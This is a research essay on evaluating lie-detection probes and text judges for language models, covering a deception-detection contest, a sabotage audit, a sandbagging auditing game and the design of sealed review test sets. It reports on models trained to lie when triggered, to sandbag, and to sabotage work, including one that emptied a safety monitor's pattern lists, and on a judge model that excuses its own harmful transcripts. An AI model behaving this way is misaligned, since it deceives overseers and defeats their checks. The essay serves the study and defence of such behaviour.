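In the contest described in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), one group of people made the lies and another tried to detect them. Nine independent teams prepared datasets in advance. The call for those teams, Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, offered each a $10,000 stipend, up to $2,000 of computing and another $15,000 on delivery. It asked for on-policy lies that went beyond the scenarios in Liars' Bench and that current methods would struggle to detect. The teams had to keep their datasets private until the contest ended.

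Each example was a conversation with a label on the model's last message. The organisers used the Liars' Bench definition of a lie and also allowed evidence within the conversation to establish what the model believed. For example, a model is lying if it receives failing test results and then reports that the code works.

A model card from Aletheia's Quest describes the belief check for one version of Qwen3.5-27B trained to lie when a trigger appeared. Its makers kept only the true-or-false questions that the original model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, 89.7% of the total. On 500 new questions, the trained model was right 98.2% of the time without the trigger. With the trigger, it gave the wrong answer to 81.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer. The model evidently still had the right answers available, but this doesn't show that it meant to deceive anyone, because training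 on one-word answers with no written reasoning could easily have taught it to answer wrongly by reflex.

Thirty teams signed up to build detectors and 19 submitted one. The most detailed account comes from EleutherAI, a research group that led the public leaderboard for most of the month. Entrants worked on three families of models, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Some were fine-tuned to lie in different styles. There were two tracks:

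- In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the model that wrote it, and consult a smaller trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge.
- In the white-box track, it could also use the suspect model's activations and output probabilities.

Detectors ran without internet access and had 30 minutes for each dataset of 400 replies. Entrants received labelled development data, but for the two validation sets, Iris and Notus, they saw only their scores.

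The development data was narrow. EleutherAI lists 23 datasets with a sample lie from each, and almost all the samples are false claims about general knowledge, such as that Somalia is a type of pasta. One of the supposed lies, that Louis Pasteur first developed pasteurisation in 1864 to process wine, seems to be roughly true.

### Three baseline probes on six test sets

The organisers supplied three baseline probes. Going by their names, one averages activations, one reads the model's response to a follow-up question, and one uses the Did-You-Lie method of Cooney and colleagues. They also supplied a judge that reads only text. EleutherAI published these AUROCs:

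| Baseline | Iris, Nemotron | Iris, Qwen | Iris, Gemma | Notus, Nemotron | Notus, Qwen | Notus, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-activation probe | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.507 | 0.480 | 0.583 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.491 | 0.854 | 0.338 | 0.507 | 0.495 | 0.705 |
| Text judge | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 |

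If each column covers 400 replies, half of them lies, the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.029. Scores between roughly 0.44 and 0.56 could therefore be due to chance. All six probe scores on Nemotron fall in that range, as do six of the nine on Notus.

The Did-You-Lie probe for Gemma scored 0.338 on Iris, which is more than five standard errors below 0.5, so it is a real inversion. On Notus, however, the same probe scored 0.705. Reversing its sign would raise the Iris score to 0.662 but lower the Notus score to 0.295.

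The data used to fit the probes may partly explain why they did better on some models than others. Of the 23 development datasets, 19 come from Qwen models, three from Gemma and one from Nemotron. On Iris, the mean-activation and follow-up probes did best on Qwen, next best on Gemma and worst on Nemotron. If the organisers fitted the baselines on these datasets, the Nemotron probes had far fewer examples to learn from. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen probes also did poorly on Notus.

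### Good rankings with bad thresholds

Several probes put the Iris replies in a fairly good order but had a threshold in the wrong place. The last column below estimates the balanced accuracy that a well-placed threshold would have given, assuming that the scores of honest and deceptive replies follow normal distributions with equal spread:

| Probe on Iris | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | With a well-placed threshold |
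|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.818 | about 0.95 |
| Mean-activation, Qwen | 0.950 | 0.635 | about 0.88 |
| Did-You-Lie, Qwen | 0.854 | 0.500 | about 0.77 |
| Mean-activation, Gemma | 0.812 | 0.560 | about 0.73 |
| Follow-up, Gemma | 0.753 | 0.505 | about 0.69 |

On the same assumption, the mean-activation probe's 0.635 on Qwen could equally mean that it caught about 27% of the lies and flagged almost no honest replies, or that it caught nearly all the lies and flagged 73% of the honest replies. The Did-You-Lie probe's 0.500 most likely means that it put every reply on the same side of its threshold.

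For the first three weeks, the organisers ranked entries by balanced accuracy. They then switched to AUROC, the measure they had announced in June, so a badly placed threshold no longer lowered an entrant's score. AUROC suits their research question, which was how much is gained by having access to a model's internals as well as its text.

### EleutherAI's own probes

EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes during the contest, mostly by taking the difference of the class means on the development data. The probes often did well on that data but fell towards chance or inverted on the leaderboard.

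After the contest, EleutherAI ran the five fixed probes it still had on its own collection of 28 datasets, totaling 6,168 examples. The datasets covered factual lies, denials of knowledge, secret-keeping, sandbagging, concealment by AI agents and several other kinds of deception. Every probe did very well on some datasets but was significantly inverted on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

This last result sounds stronger than it is. In 28 independent tests, each at the usual 5% significance level, a worthless probe would show at least one significant inversion by chance about half the time. Five such probes would all do so only about 3% of the time if their errors were independent. But probes fitted on similar data probably share many errors, so the size of the inversions matters more than the count.

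EleutherAI interprets the results to mean that probes find real signals of lying in some settings, but that these signals can play a different role in others. A shortcut, such as reply length, could produce the same results.

EleutherAI kept only one linear probe in its final white-box entry. It fitted the probe on replies to instructions to lie, using lies as positive examples and honest replies as negative ones. This is a good contrast because the probe can't score well just by detecting the instruction. Even so, EleutherAI used the probe only when a transcript involved tools and the text judge had found no factual claim to check.

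### How much the text alone revealed

The baseline judge averaged an AUROC of 0.961 on Iris without access to activations, so EleutherAI considers that set nearly solved from the start. A probe score of 0.950 on Iris is therefore weak evidence that the probe found something a reader of the transcript couldn't.

Notus was harder, and the baseline judge averaged only 0.556 on it. EleutherAI raised that to 0.885, still without activations, by giving the judge smaller tasks:

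1. The judge answered the user's question itself, with the suspect's reply hidden.
2. It rewrote the suspect's reply as a list of plain factual claims.
3. It then chose whether the reply was honest or deceptive, once with "honest" as the first option and once with "deceptive" first.

Adding signals from inside the suspect model raised EleutherAI's average over both sets from 0.926 to 0.945. Most of this extra input came from questioning the model rather than from a probe. EleutherAI showed the model its own conversation as if an auditor were reviewing it, asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". On Nemotron's Notus replies, the version with these signals scored slightly lower than the text-only version (0.905 vs. 0.923).

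This method mainly checks facts, so it works when a lie is a false claim about something the judge knows. EleutherAI doubts it would work on a stronger model that misleads by omission or slanted reporting.

A follow-up experiment by EleutherAI shows that the question can reveal the label even when the replies are identical. EleutherAI asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, then kept 60 that the model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. All 120 were paired with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer, which counts as a lie only for the questions Gemma could answer. Three judge models still scored between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether a small Qwen model could answer the question scored about 0.82, because models tend to know the same things. When only questions the judge could answer were compared with each other, or only questions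 it couldn't, its ability to separate lies from honest replies was not distinguishable from chance.

A probe could do the same, because the activation at the end of "I don't know" depends on the question before it. A probe that detected easy questions would therefore look like a detector of false denials.

### When a leaderboard becomes a selection set

Entrants could submit a new detector every 30 minutes for 31 days, which allowed nearly 1,500 attempts. EleutherAI had made 26 by the end of the second week. Its two researchers, with AI coding agents, built about 290 detectors over the month. EleutherAI used most of its submissions to test hypotheses about what worked, so Iris and Notus became part of its selection set even though it never saw the replies in them.

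Luck accounts for little of the resulting scores. Averaged over all six columns, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.012, so the best of 1,500 independent ones should reach only about 0.54. An entrant could gain more than this by deliberately combining lucky submissions, but the larger risk is that a team designs its whole method around the kinds of lie in two datasets. EleutherAI noticed this problem near the top of the leaderboard, where two detectors could differ by a few thousandths of AUROC and behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception. It assembled its 28 datasets for that reason.

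Teams could also learn about the hidden data from each other's scores. In the first week, a black-box entry reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90, while EleutherAI had 0.71. The organisers later disqualified the entry for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed, but by then EleutherAI had decided, because of that score, to concentrate on text-based methods.

The organisers held back a further test set for the final ranking, and EleutherAI published its account before they announced the results. EleutherAI's 0.945 is therefore a validation score, as is the roughly 0.97 with which a team called SAIN overtook it on the last day. The private test is much closer to a test of fixed detectors, because the organisers run the submitted code on data that had no public leaderboard. However, they had paid the dataset teams to find hard-to-detect lies, so low scores there would not mean that the detectors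 fail on ordinary lies.

One entrant, Team JSR, let others check that its probe had not changed. Its *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* provides the exact weights and threshold, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Readers can't tell from the hash how many other probes the team tried first. The probe uses the average of activations over the last 16 tokens, and the difference between that average and the one over the last 24. To limit overfitting, Team JSR restricted the weights to combinations of 17 difference-of-means directions from public data. The probe reads layer 23 of the trusted judge, not the model suspected of lying, so a high score would show that a second model can recognise lies in text but would not be evidence about the suspected model's internal state.

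### An audit for sabotage at Anthropic

In a blind audit, one group trains some models to misbehave, and auditors must work out which ones. The auditors judge a few whole models instead of hundreds of separate replies, and they can change their methods as they learn more.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the models. He classified all five correctly. His confidence that a model was a saboteur was above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

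Bowman succeeded by reading transcripts. In one, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory, and did so by emptying the lists of patterns the monitor searched for. On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts for the other two, but lost the evidence when summarising thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

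The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and they describe the result as evidence only about overt sabotage. The sample was also small. Someone guessing by coin toss would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five models right. Bowman and the people who trained the models all worked at Anthropic, so the audit was blind but not external. Treutlein and colleagues report no probe results, so the audit provides no evidence about how well probes work. To improve on the audit, a probe would have to catch saboteurs that a person reading transcripts misses.

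Bowman also knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), which describes another auditing game, reports that effective audits of language models needed hints about the undesired behaviour.

### Probes in the sandbagging game

The auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* did use deception probes. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes. In the second, they had 80 more and could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

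| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The referee counted one correct verdict in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, the auditors were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They considered Yew the most suspicious model, although it was a padded copy of the model they had been given as a trusted reference.

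The probes used the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and would have led to somewhat better verdicts than the auditors gave. They correctly indicated deception across many tasks in one sandbagging model, presumably Cedar, since Oak underperformed on only one task. But they also raised false alarms on harmless habits. The team that trained the models had deliberately added double negatives after seeing deception probes respond to them in other models. It had also chosen some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, on which a model can underperform without stating anything false. An earlier auditing game on hidden objectives, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, had no benign models built to provoke false alarms.

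The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, because they found the scores hard to interpret and had no good way to calibrate them. The rules made this harder by forbidding comparisons between the five models, which left the small reference model as the only one they knew to be benign. A high probe score could mean deception or just a habit that the reference model didn't have.

In the second phase, the auditors caught Cedar by training it on a single correct answer to a test question, after which its performance rose sharply. This method worked better than any other they tried.

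The outcome depended on the auditors' judgement as well as the probes. The auditors overruled a signal that was partly right, and another team with the same scores might have done better. To test the probes alone, the referee would have needed a rule, set before anyone saw the models, for turning each model's probe scores into a verdict. Even then, five models would be too few to estimate an error rate.

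## How a reviewer's test set would be built and read

The auditors in the sandbagging game had probe scores but no rule for turning them into verdicts. A reviewer testing a developer's probe can agree on such a rule with the developer before anyone sees a score. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends outside assessments that try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Claims about probes suit this approach because they are narrow and come with numbers.

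FAR.AI, a research organisation that studies deception in AI models, held a workshop in February 2026 with about 25 researchers from AI companies, government institutes, universities and independent groups. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that they discussed 15 principles for testing detectors, of which five emerged as strong must-haves. According to these five, researchers should say exactly what their method is supposed to detect, how they know whether a model is lying, which inputs they tested, how well the method transfers to other data, and which assumptions it depends on.

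### From a claim to a result

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. The developer states what the probe detects, on which inputs, and what result counts as a pass. | Workshop principles; the pass mark is analysis |
| 2. The developer fixes the model version and the probe's weights, layer, token positions and threshold, and publishes a hash of the files. | Team JSR published its weights, threshold and a hash; the rest is analysis |
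| 3. The reviewer writes several families of scenarios and keeps them from the developer. | The dataset teams in Aletheia's Quest worked this way |
| 4. The tested model writes its own replies. | Aletheia's Quest asked for on-policy lies |
| 5. Two people label each reply by a written rule, without seeing probe scores. | The workshop asked for ground truth; the blinding is analysis |
| 6. The reviewer publishes a hash of the labels. | Analysis |
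| 7. Someone who doesn't have the labels runs the probe once. | Analysis |
| 8. The reviewer matches scores to labels and reports the counts for each family. | Analysis, following the workshop's principle on transfer |

A testable claim might be that, in customer-service work, the probe flags at least 80% of replies in which the model tells a user something it believes is false, and at most 1% of its other replies. "The probe detects deception" is too vague to test, because the developer could dismiss any failure as the wrong kind of deception.

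Workshop participants disagreed about whether researchers must state their intended balance between false alarms and missed lies. Seven voted to call this a must-have, five a nice-to-have and two neither. One suggested requiring it for deployed methods but not for research papers. Participants also thought safety claims in a system card should meet a higher standard than exploratory research, so a developer who cites a probe as evidence about a released model should state the balance.

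The developer shouldn't see the reviewer's scenarios, but the reviewer should see the developer's fit and selection sets. Otherwise the reviewer might write scenarios that happen to resemble those sets, and the test would be in-distribution without anyone noticing.

Having the model write its own replies takes time. If it lies in 5% of runs, the reviewer needs about 2,000 runs to collect 100 lies. The honest replies from the other runs make good negative examples because they answer the same prompts, so a probe can't separate them from the lies using differences between scenarios. Labelled transcripts from another model are a poor substitute. Smith and colleagues warn that a scenario that produces deception in one model may produce something different in another.

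The labelling rule has to settle awkward cases in advance. EleutherAI gives an example from Liars' Bench in which a model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then says the city is in Luxembourg. The benchmark counts this as a lie because the model doesn't believe its last sentence, even though the reply wouldn't fool anyone. A rule that requires an intention to mislead would count it as honest. Either rule can work if both sides accept it beforehand. Labellers also need an "unclear" category, so that the reviewer can calculate the result twice, counting the unclear replies first as lies and then as honest.

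The hash of the labels protects the developer. Without it, a reviewer who wanted the probe to fail could relabel borderline replies after seeing the scores.

### The test cells

The reviewer divides the set into cells, most of which separate deception from something that often accompanies it:

| Cell | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Format swap | The same complaint arrives as a chat message, a web form or a multiple-choice question, and each version draws both honest and deceptive replies | The probe responds to layout |
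| Honest role-play | A character with a good reason to lie tells the truth | It responds to the role or the temptation |
| Honest talk about deception | The model explains how phishing emails fool people | It responds to the topic |
| Harmless trigger | A trained cue makes the model answer in rhyme | It responds to any planted switch |
| New motives for lying | The model lies to spare someone's feelings, avoid work or protect another AI system | It recognises only the motives in its fit set |
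| Same model without the bad trait | The original model honestly answers the questions that a model organism lies about | It responds to the questions |
| Text-only judge | Another language model classifies the same transcripts | If the judge catches every lie the probe catches, the probe adds no detections |

The format cell extends Devbunova's two-by-two design to lies. Each layout needs the same proportion of deceptive replies, or a probe could still score well by recognising the layout. The reviewer also has to label the replies in each layout separately, because a model that lies in conversation may pick the right answer, or refuse, when given the same question with four answer options.

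Removing only the bad trait is hard, because the fine-tuning that created it also changed activations in unrelated ways. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by FAR.AI's deception team, describes a model organism that always uses the word "incidentally" in answers about physics but denies the habit when questioned, unless it sees a password. A reviewer could ask both this model and the original whether they have the habit. Both would say no, but only the model organism would be lying.

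A probe fails to detect the lie if it gives the two denials the same score, but different scores could reflect either the lie or only the effects of fine-tuning. To tell these apart, the reviewer could fine-tune a third model to overuse a different word and admit it. This model could truthfully deny using "incidentally", so a good probe should flag only the first model's denial.

The text-only judge should come from a different model family than the model being tested. FAR.AI's team built a model that judges the safety of nearly all transcripts accurately, but rates its own transcripts as safe when they contain help with bioweapons. It recognises its own transcripts even when they aren't labelled.

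The judge and the probe also need thresholds that give the same false-positive rate. Suppose each then catches 80 of 100 lies. If both catch the same 80, adding the probe catches no more lies. If the probe catches 12 of the 20 lies that the judge misses, the two together catch 92, but they may raise up to twice as many false alarms as either alone.

Lies about general knowledge give the judge an advantage, because it can guess what the tested model knows. In EleutherAI's trivia experiment, about 96% of the questions that one model failed were also failed by the other, although the usual failure rate was only about 23%. A judge is less likely to guess correctly whether a model has a hidden verbal habit.

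Workshop participants gave simple transcripts of instructed lies some of their lower ratings as a test idea, because they found them too easy or too unlike realistic deception. Their highest-rated idea was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task without triggering the other team's monitor. The monitoring team may question the model. A reviewer with permission to fine-tune could add such a model to the test set as an extra cell.

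### How many replies and scenarios

Showing with 95% confidence that a probe's false-positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 honest replies with no false alarms. A probe with a true false-positive rate of p has a (1 − p)³⁰⁰ chance of flagging none of the 300, and this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%.

Requiring zero false alarms is hard on good probes. One with a true rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of flagging at least one of the 300 replies. The reviewer can give the same assurance about the 1% limit by testing more replies and allowing a few errors:

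| False alarms allowed | Honest replies needed | Chance that a probe with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

Label errors can also make a good probe fail the test. If 2% of 300 replies labeled honest are actually lies, a probe that catches 95% of lies will correctly flag about six replies that are then counted as false alarms.

If the probe catches 95 of 100 lies, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 89% to 98%. If it catches 19 of 20 lies from one scenario family, the interval for that family runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. A reviewer who wants a precise result for every family therefore needs many more lies than one who reports only overall recall.

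These calculations assume that the replies are independent, but replies to variants of one scenario usually aren't. A thousand variants of five scenarios may differ in names, sums of money and wording, yet a probe that misreads one version of a story will probably misread the others. If N replies come from scenarios with m replies each, and the probe's errors within a scenario have a correlation of ρ, the set is worth about

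N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent replies. For 1,000 replies to five scenarios, m is 200:

| Correlation within a scenario | Equivalent number of independent replies |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 334 |
| 0.1 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 |

With 200 scenarios and five replies to each, a correlation of 0.5 between replies to the same scenario would still leave the equivalent of 333 independent replies. Writing more scenarios is slower than generating variants, but it is usually a much better use of the reviewer's time.

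A claim can also be about the share of scenarios on which the probe works. If the probe works on all five scenarios in a family, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence only that it works on at least 55% of such scenarios. Raising this to 90% takes 29 scenarios without a failure. Both figures hold only if the reviewer drew the scenarios at random from a larger collection. A reviewer who invents the scenarios isn't really sampling at random, so the figures apply at best to other scenarios the same reviewer might have written.

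Dividing the set into cells gives a good probe more chances to fail by bad luck. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of six cells, and the results are independent, it has only a 74% chance of passing all six. The developer and reviewer should decide in advance whether one narrow failure defeats the claim.

### Why a test set wears out

A developer whose probe fails will want to improve it and try again, but each result gives them some information about the hidden replies. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used a simulation to show how misleading it can be to reuse test data. Their simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example consisted of 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

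The analyst looked for entries that correlated with the label in the same direction on both the training and held-out sets, then classified each example by a vote of the 500 strongest. The classifier's reported accuracy on the held-out examples was over 63%, but the analyst had already used those examples to choose the entries. Probes are also linear, and activations also have thousands of entries, so a developer who received the reviewer's labelled replies after a failure could make the same mistake.

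Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout, which limits what the analyst learns from the held-out data. It compares a result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst receives only a confirmation. If they aren't, the analyst receives a figure with noise deliberately added. The analyst can ask a very large number of questions this way, as long as few of them expose overfitting.

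Thresholdout is a poor fit for a reviewer's test set because its guarantee assumes that all the examples are drawn independently from the same source. The reviewer deliberately writes scenarios unlike the developer's, so a probe's results on the two sets will often differ, and Thresholdout will quickly use up the limited number of noisy answers it can give.

More simply, the reviewer can return only a yes or no, as in *The Generic Holdout* (2018). Suppose a bad probe has a 0.5% chance of passing by luck, and the reviewer stops testing once a probe passes. A developer can reach a tenth attempt only if the first nine fail, so the developer could have chosen all ten probes in advance. If all ten are bad, the chance that one passes is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%.

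This argument no longer holds if the reviewer also says which families the probe failed. With six families, a probe can fail on 63 different combinations of them, so nine failures could produce more than 10¹⁶ sequences of answers, each of which could lead the developer to a different tenth probe. But results by family are too useful to withhold, so the reviewer could put half the scenarios in each family into an open set and half into a sealed one, then give full results on the open set and only a pass or fail on the sealed set. After the last attempt, the reviewer can publish everything and retire the set.

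### Access needed for each version

| Access | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The developer returns a score for each reply | All cells that use ordinary prompts | Checking the scores independently or finding out why a cell failed |
| The reviewer gets activations | Recalculating scores, comparing the probe with irrelevant directions, and fitting new probes to failed cells | Cells that need specially trained models |
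| The reviewer may fine-tune the model | Harmless triggers, hidden habits and matched control models | Confirmed cases of natural strategic deception |

A reviewer who receives only scores has to trust that the developer ran the agreed probe. Watching the run on the developer's premises and checking the hash would help. The reviewer could also include some replies twice under different labels and check that both copies receive the same score, as they should.

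A reviewer can use activations to help explain why a probe failed. If a new probe fitted on half the scenarios in a failed cell does well on the other half, the layer contained usable information that the developer's probe missed. If the new probe also fails, the layer may not contain the information in a form that a linear probe can read. Storing one averaged activation per reply, with 8,000 entries of two bytes each, takes only 32 megabytes for 2,000 replies.

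A developer who won't let outsiders fine-tune a model could train the required versions to the reviewer's specification. The developer would then know about those cells in advance, so the reviewer should order more models than the test will use.

### What the 2026 commitments allow

In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the steps as voluntary and reports that the document indicated the government would not impose regulation for now. Outside evaluators also have no uniform rules, so their access depends largely on what each company agrees to.

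Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. If this access includes the tools that Anthropic's interpretability researchers use, METR could run most of the cells above. Anthropic's standing policy is narrower. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a third party reviews a risk report if the model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted.

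OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four outside organisations. OpenAI says that they will get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on their task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems among them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further details, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own part:

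| Organisation | Task | Possible use in a probe test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Finds out whether models try to subvert controls and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable | Collecting replies from several versions of a model |
| Goodfire | Analyses model internals during training | Computing activations |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, assesses its monitors | Testing a fixed detector |
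| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Checking the developer's own test sets |

None of these tasks is a sealed test of a deception probe, though METR's work on monitors comes closest. Goodfire has the most relevant skills, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms of access would also restrict such a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, and that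 Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Readers might therefore learn that a probe failed without seeing the counts for each scenario family.

Critics say the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One critic, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Talking to employees would be a good way for a reviewer testing a probe to find out how many probes the developer tried before choosing one.

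### Objections from developers

The cells test whether the probe detects what the developer says it detects. A developer could fairly object that a set full of honest spies and fraud lectures is too unlike real use to predict the number of false alarms. The developer can estimate that number by also running the fixed probe on a random sample of ordinary traffic. The cells should still stay within the developer's claim, so if the claim is limited to customer service, the honest role-play and new motives should come from customer service too.

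Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR how hard it is to make sure that results are informative outside the tested settings. This is equally true of a developer's own test set, which usually has less variety.

Disputes over labels are harder to resolve. The developer should be able to challenge labels after fixing the probe but before seeing any scores, and a third party should decide each case. The reviewer can then report the result with and without the challenged replies. If the verdict depends on whether those replies are included, the test is inconclusive. The set can't be reused after this process, because a developer who has read the replies could tune the next probe to them.

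A failure counts against any claim the developer made for that version of the probe, even if the developer can retrain it on the failed cell. Developers should retrain the probe if doing so improves the monitor, but they then need to test it on new scenarios, since the old ones have become part of its fit set. If every new family of lies requires another round of training, the probe is unlikely to catch a kind of lie that nobody has anticipated.

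Security is a more serious concern. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. But a test run on the developer's own computers can return a table of scores without releasing the weights of the model or the probe. The concern is stronger when a reviewer wants to train versions of a powerful model to deceive people. The developer could reasonably insist on keeping those versions in a closed environment. The reviewer also takes a risk, because the test scenarios could end up in a future model's training data.

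### What a pass would leave open

A reviewer's test set, like the developer's, contains no confirmed examples of strategic deception that arose without prompting or special training, because nobody has any. Its lies come from situations that the reviewer arranged, where someone could independently establish that the model's statements were false.

Whether success on these lies carries over to natural deception depends on whether the model uses some of the same internal mechanisms for both. Smith and colleagues treat this as an open question. Their extreme counterexample is a model that looks up every reply in an enormous table. Some replies might be deceptive, but nothing inside the model would mark them as a group. They also describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no internal feature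 for this tactic, because it finds each move through a separate search. They don't think language models work exactly this way, but they expect simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms. Many of the lies a reviewer can train into a model may be of these simpler kinds.

A pass also applies only to the model version the reviewer tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Testing the probe on each intermediate version would cover more of that period, but the repeated use would make the test set unreliable sooner.

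Further training could weaken the probe, especially if the developer rewards the model for low probe scores. Nine of the workshop participants voted to drop the requirement that every study test for this, five called it a nice-to-have and two called it a must-have. One suggestion was that researchers at least state whether they claim a method is safe to train against.

One workshop group recommended reporting what a monitor is robust to instead of a pass or fail. For an imaginary customer-service probe, the final report might state that it caught 88 of 100 lies about refunds but 41 of 100 lies told to spare a customer's feelings, and flagged two of 628 honest replies. The report should also state that the developer makes no claim about training against the probe, and that no one has tested it on a model that deceives its developer on its own initiative.
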